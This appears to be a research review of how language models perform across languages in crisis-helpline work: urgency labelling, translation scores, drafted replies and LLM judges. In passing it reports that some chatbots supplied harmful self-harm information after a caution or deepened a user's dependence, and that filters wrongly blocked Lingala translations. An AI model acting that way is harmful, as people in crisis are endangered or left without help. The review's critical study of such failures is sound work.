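Ticona and Anastasopoulos had ChatGPT write short descriptions of natural disasters and similar emergencies at six levels of urgency, from "not urgent" to "critical", and picked 100 by hand. They translated these from English into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for more than 200 languages. Llama 3.2, a general-purpose LLM, then labelled the urgency of each scenario in each language, using instructions and one example per level written in that language.

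| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent |
| Tornado in the city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not urgent |
| Rivers rising fast, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not urgent |
| Strong winds, trees need trimming | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent | No valid label |

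These are the four scenarios whose labels varied most, so the labels for a typical scenario would vary less. The labels in the English column are also poor. In English, Llama rated trimming trees as more urgent than opening shelters beside a rising river.

Llama gave a valid label for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. In the others, it more often refused, made something up or answered outside the six categories. A program looked for one of the six labels in each answer, so it may also have missed answers that a person would have understood.

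### Translation faults and model faults

According to the paper's appendix, the Llama model had 1 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest LLM in the Lebanese study. Indonesian, Marathi, Chinese and Amharic are not among the eight languages it officially supports. The same model scored 1.4 out of 100 when Ticona and Anastasopoulos had it translate Amharic into English, so it could hardly read the language.

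Some of the translations were faulty too. The Chinese version of the gas leak reads more like an "atmosphere leak", and the Marathi version of the storm leaves out the request for help. But the Marathi and Amharic versions of the gas leak still mention a large leak and the need to send teams immediately, so their low ratings must come from Llama or from its machine-translated instructions. Llama also rated the Spanish tornado scenario "low", although it officially supports Spanish and the translation still describes widespread destruction.

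To separate the two kinds of fault, native speakers could correct the scenarios and instructions before the model receives them. If the labels still varied, translation would not be the cause.

### Did people agree?

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also recruited eight graduate students in the United States, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Each student labelled half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language. The students used each of the six labels about as often in one language as in another. Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that people judge urgency consistently whatever the language, but similar totals don't show this, because two people can each label ten scenarios critical without choosing the same ten.

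A better check is whether the same scenario got the same label in English and in translation. The paper has one grid of such changes for people and one for Llama, but its text and its figure don't match. The text describes the human labels as mostly stable, yet the percentages it quotes for people come from the grid in which labels scatter widely. The percentages in each grid fit whole-number counts that add up to exactly 100 scenarios, which makes it possible to count the matches:

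| | Grid quoted for people | Grid quoted for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with the same label in English and translation | 17 | 37 |
| Matches expected by chance | 22 | 34 |

Neither grid shows much more agreement than chance. People surely agree more than that on whether a tornado is more urgent than a loose branch, so the researchers may have misaligned the labels when they assembled the grid. Until someone corrects the grid, the study is weak evidence that people are consistent.

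Llama's translated label in this grid is an average over 13 languages, which hides large swings in individual languages. The average was "high" for 55% of the scenarios that Llama had rated critical in English and 52% of those it had rated medium, so its English labels are almost no help in predicting its labels in other languages. Llama may read the other languages badly, but its English labels may also be close to arbitrary, and the paper gives no accuracy score for English.

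The study shows that this small model can't be trusted to sort emergencies by urgency in these languages, but it leaves open whether language alone causes the failures and whether larger models would behave the same way.

### How spBLEU scores a translation

For a separate translation test, the researchers used TICO-19, a collection of COVID-19 texts that people had translated from English. It has about 2,000 test sentences per language. The measure was spBLEU, a version of BLEU, which compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the short runs of words they share:

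BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the same share for two-word runs, and so on up to p₄, for four-word runs. B lowers the score if the machine translation is shorter than the human one, and is 1 otherwise.

Suppose the human translation is "boil the water before you drink it" and the machine produces "do not boil the water before you drink it". The four shares are 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and BLEU is 73, even though the advice is now dangerous. "Heat water until it bubbles before drinking" gives the right advice but scores zero because it shares no two-word run with the human version. These scoring errors partly average out over 2,000 sentences, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that every warning was translated correctly.

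BLEU requires text divided into words, but Burmese and Khmer do not put spaces between words. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) therefore introduced spBLEU, which splits the system's translation and the reference translation into pieces from a single vocabulary of 256,000 entries, built from text in 101 languages, and then applies the BLEU formula to the pieces. In tests on Pashto, Russian and Chinese, spBLEU ranked translation systems in much the same order as human judges did. Those tests compared systems within one language, so they don't show that a score of 30 means the same quality in Tigrinya as in French.

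### COVID-19 text, from English and into English

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested NLLB-200, Llama 3.2, and two multilingual LLMs, Aya-101 and X-ALMA. The best scores for translation from English were 16.8 for Tigrinya and 20.8 for Sorani Kurdish, both from NLLB-200. The researchers' rule of thumb is that a score below 20 means much of the information is lost, and a score above 35 generally means the translation is understandable.

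Several other entries look wrong. For translation from English into Indonesian, Urdu, Russian and French, NLLB-200's spBLEU score in each language is identical to two decimals to its score on chrF++, which also counts shared runs of letters. Scores from two different formulas would almost never match this closely. NLLB-200 also has an spBLEU of only 5.6 for Spanish, one of the easiest languages for machine translation, but 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde, one of the hardest.

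Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on the same collection in May and June 2026, which allows a check on chrF++:

| From English into | NLLB-200 | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Latin American Spanish | 22.8 | 75.1 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 62.1 | 24.0 |
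| Kurmanji Kurdish | 72.7 | 44.7 |
| Dari | 15.5 | 48.2 |

The Tigrinya and Sorani scores are sound. The others appear to be listed beside the wrong languages, and X-ALMA's scores show a similar pattern. This undermines most of the paper's results for individual languages, as well as its claim that NLLB-200 performs evenly across regions.

If the scores were only swapped between languages, the averages over all 30 are still correct. NLLB-200 averaged 41.4 into English and 32.4 from English, Aya-101 33.4 and 22.4, and Llama 14.2 and 7.4. X-ALMA scored higher from English, averaging 16.6 compared with 10.0 into English. Scores in different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but *FLORES-101* and Bansal and colleagues also found that translation into English usually scores higher. A helpline that translates messages into English to classify them is therefore using the direction that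 usually works better, but if it also translates its replies from English, it depends on the weaker direction too.

A low BLEU score can also exaggerate how much meaning is lost. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found BLEU scores from 15.5 to 54.3 across eight languages, while a measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 0.94 and 0.98 out of 1. The LLMs often seemed to phrase things differently from professional translators. But a similarity measure like this one might overlook a single missing "not".

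Bansal and colleagues had people rate a sample of translations into English, which is better evidence. Raters judged 85% of Gemini's sentences from Eritrean Tigrinya usable in a crisis, compared with 66% of Microsoft's. About 7% of Gemini's sentences and 11% of Microsoft's had critical errors, such as a misleading mistranslation. Most raters found critical errors in more than half of Gemini's sentences from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Nobody rated translations out of English, where a mistake would reach the person asking for help.

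Some errors would be hard for an English-speaking volunteer to notice. For example, GPT-4o translated a Fulfulde phrase about having a fever as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." OpenAI's content filters also blocked 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala, often after misclassifying text about the pandemic as hate speech or other harmful content. A helpline that relied on this system would receive no translation of those messages.

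### Urgency with stronger models

More recent tests of stronger models cover far fewer languages and don't repeat the 100 scenarios. They suggest that small models' answers vary the most between languages, but that language can still change the advice people get.

For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues wrote 12 health questions in English and Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Three described emergencies, such as a child with malaria who cannot drink. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers on a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). Five models small enough to run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A much stronger model, accessed through Google's Gemini service, averaged 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa.

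The strong model's result rests on very little evidence. Some of its calls failed, and the published averages are exactly what it would get if it had answered only the four tuberculosis questions in each language. Only one of the four described an emergency, a patient coughing up blood. The small models averaged 1.60 in English and 0.05 in Hausa on the same questions, so the strong model was clearly better on them in Hausa. It remains untested on other emergencies in Hausa.

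One small model timed out on most Hausa questions, and another sometimes answered in Swahili. The two raters often disagreed about whether unintelligible advice in an emergency counts as harmful. After they agreed to count it, 25% of the small models' Hausa answers were rated harmful, compared with 38% in the first count. This rule makes sense for a helpline because a garbled reply can waste time for someone in danger.

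In Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, the strong model is Gemini 3.5 Flash and the evidence is one case in six languages. A 38-year-old has had a headache for two weeks, with nausea and increasingly blurred vision. Wong ran each prompt 30 times and recorded how often the model advised going to an emergency room:

| Language | No location given | Patient in the United States |
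|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

When the prompt gave no location, the model's average severity score was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, so it evidently recognized the symptoms, but its advice still differed. Wong argues that the model infers the patient's country from the language and gives advice that follows that country's customs. In support of this, placing the English-speaking patient in Mumbai lowered the rate from 30% to zero. When the Japanese prompt was first translated into English, the rate rose from zero to 37%, so the Japanese text still conveyed the symptoms.

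Location can't be the whole explanation, because the rates still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every patient was in the United States. That gap is too large to be chance variation between runs. Wong wrote the prompts separately in each language and had no native speakers check them, so small differences in wording may have affected the rates. This patient also has no agreed right answer, and 30 runs of one case are weak evidence about other emergencies. A service could easily include the caller's country in the instructions, but it would then need to check each language again, because adding the country raised the rates by very different amounts in this test.

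*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), the closest of these studies to a crisis line's work, compared English and Chinese prompts. When prompted in Chinese, the models underestimated how severe depression was. If a helpline used such ratings to order a shared queue, people writing in Chinese would wait longer.

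## Replies drafted by models for people in crisis

Researchers can compare a model's urgency label with a counsellor's, but a drafted reply is harder to judge because good counsellors would answer the same message in different ways, and a fluent answer can still do harm. For example, a volunteer answering the message about giving one's sister the cat might ask what "when I'm not around" means or ask directly about suicide, and either could be right. A draft that praised the writer for finding the cat a good home would read just as smoothly but miss the warning.

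Warm replies can still be harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a test with simulated users, describes several such replies. In one case, the chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence on it and made suicidal thoughts seem normal.

Clinicians also find replies hard to judge unless the question is narrow. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged whether chatbot replies met specific criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.64. When clinicians labelled each turn of the same conversations, kappa was about 0.03, barely above chance, and the researchers dropped that analysis. The studies below mostly use narrower tests. Some compare a draft with what a counsellor wrote at that point, and others check it against a description of what a good reply should do.

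### CARE and Sahar's best-rated chats

Astrin and colleagues built CARE from Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They fine-tuned it separately for Hebrew and Arabic, using a single consumer graphics card. For each language, they picked 1,000 chats rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, trained on 800 and kept 200 for testing.

Each training example is a chat up to a certain point, followed by the volunteer's next message. The 800 chats yielded 12,100 examples in Hebrew and 9,970 in Arabic. The model receives the whole chat so far, but training corrects only its predictions of the volunteer's words, so it learns to write like the volunteer and not like the person in distress.

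In the test, CARE drafted the volunteer's next message at 3,097 points in the Hebrew chats and 2,997 in the Arabic ones. Three models without this training (Gemma itself, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B) were given the same task and instructions. Privacy rules kept commercial models such as GPT-4o out of the comparison.

Five kinds of score compare the drafts with the volunteers' messages:

- **ROUGE** measures how much of the volunteer's message the draft contains. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
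- **BLEU**, the translation score described earlier, works in the other direction and measures how much of the draft occurs in the volunteer's message.
- **BERTScore** uses an encoder to turn each word into numbers that reflect its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so different words with similar meanings earn credit.
- **Perplexity** is exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability of each of the draft's N tokens according to a small model, GPT-2, that the researchers trained only on Sahar volunteers' messages. A low value means the draft sounds like a Sahar volunteer.
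- **Support Intent Match (SIM)**, a new measure, is the share of drafts that use the same strategy as the volunteer. A classifier sorts both messages into reflection, prompting (asking an open question), suggestion or neutral.

Suppose the volunteer wrote "It sounds like you feel alone tonight." The draft "It sounds like you feel fine tonight" contains six of the seven words and four of the six word pairs, so its ROUGE-1 is 0.86 and its ROUGE-2 is 0.67. It would probably also count as a reflection, and so match on SIM, even though it tells a lonely person that they feel fine. "That must be so lonely" would score zero on ROUGE, but a volunteer could well send it.

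The table compares CARE with the best of the three other models on each score.

| Score | Hebrew, best other model | Hebrew, CARE | Arabic, best other model | Arabic, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.150 | 0.235 | 0.075 | 0.327 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.006 | 0.235 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.126 | 0.217 | 0.064 | 0.312 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 2.1 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 20.4 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.52 | 3.34 | 6.80 | 2.63 |

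CARE also had the highest BERTScore in both languages, and its SIM was 0.53 in Hebrew and 0.74 in Arabic, well above the other models. The differences are far too large to be chance, even given that the roughly 3,000 drafts in each language come from only 200 chats.

Astrin and colleagues illustrate the change in style with replies to someone in deep distress. Gemma without the extra training wrote, "I recommend that you reach out to a mental health professional." One of CARE's replies begins, "Dear, I hear your disappointment.. maybe even your frustration.." The second sounds much more like a person listening. But every model had instructions to suggest professional help or emergency services if someone was in immediate distress or mentioned self-harm, so Gemma may have been following them.

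### How good is a reply that sounds like Sahar?

These scores show that CARE learned to write like Sahar's volunteers. Whether its drafts are helpful depends first on the chats it learned from. Each volunteer rated the effectiveness of their own chats, but the people who sought help gave no such rating. A volunteer may rate a chat highly because the person was polite and thanked them.

Selecting chats this way probably also removed many of the hardest ones, such as those where the person left abruptly. At Sahar's overall rates, 200 chats would include about 34 with suicide risk in Hebrew and 19 in Arabic, and the selection may have left fewer. CARE's results do not separate these chats from the rest, so good drafts about loneliness could obscure bad drafts about suicide in the average.

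SIM is the measure closest to what counsellors care about, but its classifiers were trained on error-prone labels. A psychologist labelled the strategies in 5,038 volunteer messages from 150 chats, and Astrin and colleagues used these labels to check Gemma-3-12B, the same model that CARE adapts. Gemma's F1 was 78% for prompting, 73% for reflection, 70% for neutral messages and only 49% for suggestions, the category in which a draft might propose a step towards safety. They then had Gemma label all the Hebrew and Arabic chats and trained SIM's two encoder classifiers on those labels. If Gemma tends to mistake some advice for reflection, the classifiers will probably learn the same mistake and apply it to CARE's drafts.

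SIM isn't corrected for chance either. If 65% of volunteers' messages were reflections, a model that wrote only reflections would score 0.65. Without knowing how often volunteers used each strategy in each language, readers can't tell how much judgement a model needs to score 0.74.

The perplexity results don't fit well with the others. In Hebrew, plain Gemma's perplexity is within about 5% of CARE's, which would suggest that it already sounds almost like a Sahar volunteer, but its ROUGE-2 is a ninth of CARE's. Predictable text also gets good perplexity scores, so "I'm here, I'm listening" would score well anywhere in a chat, even right after someone disclosed a plan.

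No clinician rated the drafts, and no volunteer used them in a chat. Astrin and colleagues list the lack of expert evaluation among the study's limits. Another useful comparison would be with plain Gemma given a few of Sahar's replies in its instructions. If it picked up the style from those examples, the comparison would show how much fine-tuning adds beyond style.

### Higher scores in Arabic

CARE scores higher in Arabic than in Hebrew on every measure in the table. The models without extra training score lower in Arabic; Gemma's ROUGE-1 is 0.138 in Hebrew and 0.075 in Arabic. The ranking of the two languages by these scores therefore depends on the model.

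Overlap scores aren't comparable between languages because they depend on how each language builds words and how much its writers vary their spelling. Dialectal Arabic has no standard spelling, which should lower its scores, if anything. This might partly explain the low scores of the untrained models, or those models may have replied in formal Arabic to people writing in dialect.

CARE's high Arabic scores may come from stock phrases. When two people independently express the same idea, they usually share some words but few word pairs. In Arabic, CARE's ROUGE-2 is 72% of its ROUGE-1, compared with 47% in Hebrew. A model could get almost exactly the Arabic scores by reproducing one message in five word for word and matching little of the rest. Greetings and set phrases of comfort could easily make up a fifth of a chat. If Sahar's smaller Arabic team uses more of them, or if the same few volunteers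 wrote both the training and the test chats, the scores would rise without any improvement in the drafts that matter most.

The selection of chats also differed, as the 1,000 Arabic chats are 42% of those available in Arabic, while the 1,000 Hebrew chats are about 3% of those in Hebrew. To compare the quality of support, bilingual counsellors would have to rate drafts in both languages by the same standard.

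### What clinicians ask of a chatbot

DistressBench doesn't depend on matching a counsellor's wording. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, 6,901 in total, with a weight for each. A language model drafted most of the lists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its criteria and added 1,731 more. The score for a reply is

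score = Σ (weights of the criteria it meets) / Σ (all weights).

If, for example, asking about immediate danger had a weight of 20, naming a crisis service 10 and not lecturing 5, a reply that met every criterion except naming a service would score 25/35, or 71%. The 25 models that Rein and colleagues tested had the same median score. The best model scored 88.4%, and replies that clinicians had written or edited while able to see the criteria scored 98.7%.

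| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offer usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models are good at avoiding harm but weaker at the active parts of crisis support. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for resources. This figure overstates the problem, because in a sample of 200 such cases, 94.5% still offered some route to human help. However, 18% offered none in the final reply, which is the only one scored.

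Longer replies scored higher. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. A volunteer handling four chats at once would have little use for a 747-word draft.

DistressBench's criteria assume that only the chatbot is answering. Gemma's advice to see a professional, which Astrin and colleagues found detached, might well earn credit, while CARE's reflective reply would miss any criterion that required a referral. People who contact Sahar's helpline have already reached human help, so the reflective reply may be better there. A helpline therefore can't use the DistressBench ranking alone to choose a model for drafting replies, even in English.

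### Rare harm in ordinary messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) used less polished material. Its 2,046 English user messages came from 12 public collections, which include forum posts, counselling transcripts and synthetic conversations. Five models answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini then rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a scale designed by psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness. The table gives the share of replies it rated as harmful.

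| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% | 0.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.79% |

The last column looks reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

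Many failures came from indirect messages. One person wrote that they had drafted a farewell letter and asked for a checklist of what else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o mini took this as a resignation and advised them to arrange an exit interview. That reading is possible without context, but it would be a serious mistake on a crisis line. Grok 4 Fast often failed differently, opening with a caution and then supplying the harmful information.

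Passing the output of a risk classifier like SR-BERT to the model that drafts the reply may not prevent such errors. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) found that information of this kind did not reliably make replies safer. In some settings it made models less likely to overlook the problem but more likely to give inaccurate information. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models gave dangerous answers to messages they could correctly label as a crisis. A helpline would therefore have to test the classifier and the drafting model together.

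Neither DistressBench nor *Between Help and Harm* includes a second language. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety test that includes questions about self-harm, compared English with Urdu, Hindi and Mandarin. Weaker models did substantially worse in Urdu across many kinds of question, including harmless ones, while stronger models declined less. This matches general language tests, where the smallest models' scores drop the most outside English.

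### A number that works where the person is

*Please Reach Out* (2026) found that nearly all model replies to messages implying suicidal thoughts included at least one referral. Some models mostly referred people to mental health professionals, and others mostly to helplines, whose numbers are useful only if they work in the person's country.

Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a study in which researchers in Wrocław, Poland, sent increasingly alarming messages to 29 chatbots. Scienceline reports that 23 of them suggested emergency care, but 18 of those at first gave numbers for another country. Wojciech Pichowicz, who led the study, told Science in Poland that many apps listed American numbers, and that only slightly more than half gave the correct local number even after the user had entered a country. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also received mostly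 American contacts when they ran their tests outside the United States. DistressBench would not detect this problem, because its criteria are written for American services.

Language may also affect whether a model gives a helpline number. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude with one request for emotional support in six languages. Claude recommended professional help in all six but gave a national helpline number only in German. Since the test used a single request, its wording might explain the difference.

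*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) shows how unstable such results can be. In this benchmark, one model plays a distressed person over several turns, and another scores the whole conversation. The criteria call for crisis services that fit the user, such as Mexico's Línea de la Vida for Mexicans and the 988 line for Americans. Across five runs of the same scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's score for crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 out of 10. Researchers who test each language only once could easily mistake this variation for a performance gap between languages.

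EMPATH has scenarios in Mexican Spanish and American English, but the published results cover only the Spanish ones. No published test seems to give models the same crisis messages in many languages and check whether the helpline numbers in their replies work in the person's country. Such a test would need to vary language and country separately, because an Arabic speaker may be in Lebanon, Israel or Germany, and a model that infers the country from the language will sometimes give a number that doesn't work there.

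Researchers cannot safely produce test messages by telling a model to play the same patient in another language. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) found that the intended severity of depression was recognisable less often in generated conversations in Bengali and Hindi than in English. Speakers of each language would have to check the messages before anyone tested a model on them.

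### When the judge is also a model

Most of these studies use LLMs to score replies, because experts can't read tens of thousands of them. This can work in English when the criteria are narrow. The majority vote of DistressBench's three LLM judges agreed with individual clinicians at a kappa of 0.73, higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, wrote the lowest-scoring replies of all 25 models, which suggests that checking a reply against a written criterion is easier than writing a good reply.

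Broader scales leave more room for lenient scoring. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) found in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* that three leading models rated replies to suicidal people too favourably, even though two of them did at least as well overall as mental health professionals had in earlier studies. In EMPATH, replacing a 10-point scale with five yes-or-no questions per topic lowered the average score from 8.5 to 7.1 and changed which model ranked first. In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o mini's ratings were within one point of the human raters' 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two humans.

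*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on LLM judges outside English. Three models answered 500 messages about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension, in both English and Ukrainian. Three other LLMs scored all the replies from 1 to 5, and one native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English scored a tenth of them, about 50 per model in each language. The table shows how the average scores changed from English to Ukrainian.

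| Model | Empathy: human | Empathy: LLMs | Naturalness: human | Naturalness: LLMs | Cultural fit: human | Cultural fit: LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.72 | −0.10 | −0.86 | +0.28 | −1.20 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.12 | −0.24 | −1.76 | −0.16 | −1.10 | +0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.42 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.85 |

The human rater scored Gemini and Llama much lower in Ukrainian than in English, and Llama often used clichés and stiff, translated phrases. The LLM judges' scores changed little for empathy and rose for cultural fit. The judges may have counted any reply in Ukrainian as adapted to Ukrainian culture, while the English replies had no such feature to reward. Across the 300 replies that both had scored, human and LLM scores correlated at 0.20 for empathy, 0.15 for naturalness and −0.10 for cultural fit, where 1 would be perfect agreement and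 0 none.

One rater is weak evidence for this conclusion. People notice awkward phrasing more easily in their native language, which would lower the Ukrainian scores, but it should have lowered DeepSeek's too, and those held steady or rose. The human and LLM judges clearly applied different criteria, and a second Ukrainian rater would help show which scores to trust. None of the messages was specifically about suicide, so the study provides little evidence of how safe the replies would be for someone at immediate risk.

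*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared model judges' verdicts in English with their verdicts in other languages. Consistency was higher for European languages than for Arabic or Telugu. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts in English and Telugu agreed no better than chance (kappa = 0.002). This inconsistency is another reason to check a model's ratings of Telugu replies to people in distress before relying on them.

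Many researchers skip that check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. It found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much, and that most studies used only one judge. It also warns that judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, which would make a gap look smaller than it is.

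In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), an LLM judge rated replies in Hebrew, Hindi and Swahili consistently below those in English. The researchers translated some replies to check whether the judge was simply giving other languages lower scores regardless of content. English replies translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English, so the Hindi replies were probably worse in content. This doesn't show that the judge is neutral between languages. Testing that would require comparing its scores for the same reply before and after translation, and having a Hindi speaker confirm that the translation had changed nothing important.

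## What gaps mean for people who use these services

How much harm a performance gap causes depends on what the model does in the service and whether anyone can notice its mistakes. The table below follows a hypothetical caller, an Arabic speaker with suicidal thoughts, from looking for help to getting a reply. Because the strength of the evidence varies, the table uses "observed" for something that happened in a service in use, "inferred" for something that follows from errors in tests, and "conjectured" for something plausible but unmeasured.

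| Step | What can go wrong | Standing | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a line in Arabic | The line is closed or has no Arabic speaker | Observed | Nobody, if the person gives up and leaves no record |
| Waiting | No other centre can take over the queue in that language | Observed; longer waits are inferred | A manager who tracks waiting times by language |
| Transcription or translation | The program misreads dialect or spelling | Observed in a demonstration and in tests | The caller, if the service shows them the translation |
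| Risk flag | The model does not flag the caller | Inferred | The counsellor, if there is one in the conversation |
| Human response | A cold reply, or a needless police visit | Conjectured where a model is the cause | The counsellor and the supervisor |

The published tests of the Hebrew and Lebanese risk models all used past conversations. Ma and colleagues say a helpline should test the model on consecutive calls as they arrive before using it in practice, because factors such as call length limited their own sample. MATRI, the Indian maternal health assistant, has had a randomised pilot with live users, but the main results are not separated by language. None of these studies measured whether users of one language came to more harm than users of another.

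### Finding a line and waiting for an answer

Sahar's Hebrew line is open 24 hours a day and its Arabic line for six, so for the other 18 hours an Arabic speaker in crisis has to wait, write in Hebrew or look elsewhere. Language models did not cause this gap, and it probably matters more to callers than a difference of a few points in a model's F1 score.

Language can also affect how long people wait for the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the national line in the United States. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for Congress, calls in English move to a national backup centre after about two minutes if the local centre is too busy, and texts and chats move after about five. The backup centres work only in English, so anyone who chose the Spanish service stays in its queue, which has no maximum waiting time.

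The Spanish service lacks the backup centres that the English one relies on heavily. Those centres answered about 58% of all texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025. Whether Spanish speakers wait longer depends on how many Spanish-speaking counsellors are on duty. According to Fortune (2023), the number of centres taking calls in Spanish grew from three to seven in 2022, and the line added Spanish texts and chats in July 2023. The risk of longer waits is greatest when demand jumps. Over the whole line, the monthly average wait for a text ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

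A separate service can still answer quickly. The 988 line has videophone counsellors for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and their average monthly answering time ranged from 12 to 22 seconds across the months GAO examined, compared with 31 to 39 seconds for ordinary calls. The videophone service is much smaller, with at most about 7,000 calls a month, but it shows that enough dedicated staff can make up for the lack of a backup.

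The line relies on telephone interpreters for other languages. LanguageLine, the company that supplies them, advertises Spanish and more than 240 other languages. Interpreters help people who can speak aloud, but someone hiding from a violent partner may need to text. The line's text and chat services are in English and Spanish.

Interpreted calls can also fail. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study reveals that language-based discrimination limits access to mental health services* describes a caller seeking mental health care in Spanish from clinics in California. One receptionist connected her to an interpreter and then dropped off the line, leaving her alone with the interpreter. It happened again when she called back. These were clinics, not helplines, but a fair comparison between interpreted calls and a translation program should count such failures.

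Some child helplines in Africa cover many languages by hiring staff who speak them. Zambia's has counsellors in English and all seven major Zambian languages, and five more who between them speak Amharic, Arabic, French, Lingala and Swahili, according to UNICEF's *A Lifeline for Zambia’s Children*. Uganda's Sauti 116, which also supports survivors of gender-based violence, hires staff from different regions to cover more languages, allAfrica's *From Helpline to Lifeline* reports. Callers whose language is covered may still not get an answer. The Zambian line takes up to 2,000 calls a day and gives at least 1,300 responses, so as many as 700 calls may go without a response on the busiest days.

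### Pressure to use a second language

People who cannot get help in their own language may use another, and figures from an emergency centre in Ohio hint at how common this is. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026), a case study of the centre, reports that 6.4% of area residents over the age of five speak English "less than very well". Interpreters helped with about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%. If the residents with limited English had phoned as often as everyone else and always needed an interpreter, interpreters would have helped with about 43,000 calls.

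Many of them probably speak enough English to report a fire, and others have a relative who can call. Some may not call at all. The figures don't distinguish these groups, so they are only weak evidence of pressure to use English. At MomConnect, the South African maternal health service, far more questions were entirely in English than users' registered languages would suggest, which is another hint of this pressure.

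Writing in a second language might make a person's risk harder for a model to detect, though this is conjecture. The person may know words for "sad" and "tired" but not for the particular kind of despair they feel. A model that learned from native speakers' chats might then miss the risk. The helpline would record the miss as an error in Hebrew or English, so a comparison of scores by language would not attribute it to the language the person would have preferred.

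### A translation that only one side can see

The Ohio centre is also the clearest example of machine translation in a live emergency service. It lets people text 911 in 55 languages, using software that a supplier says is built on Microsoft's commercial translation service. A human dispatcher reads the translation and answers. At the end of September 2025, two of the paper's authors visited the centre with colleagues who support immigrant and refugee victims of crime. The colleagues tested the system in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali, using the kinds of phrases people really text.

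In Arabic, the system was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it struggled with dialect words and spellings. It recognised Nepali only in Devanagari. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community that almost always texts in Latin letters, and the colleague who tested the system in Nepali was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. Studies of Lebanese calls and romanised Hindi messages found the same weaknesses in other models.

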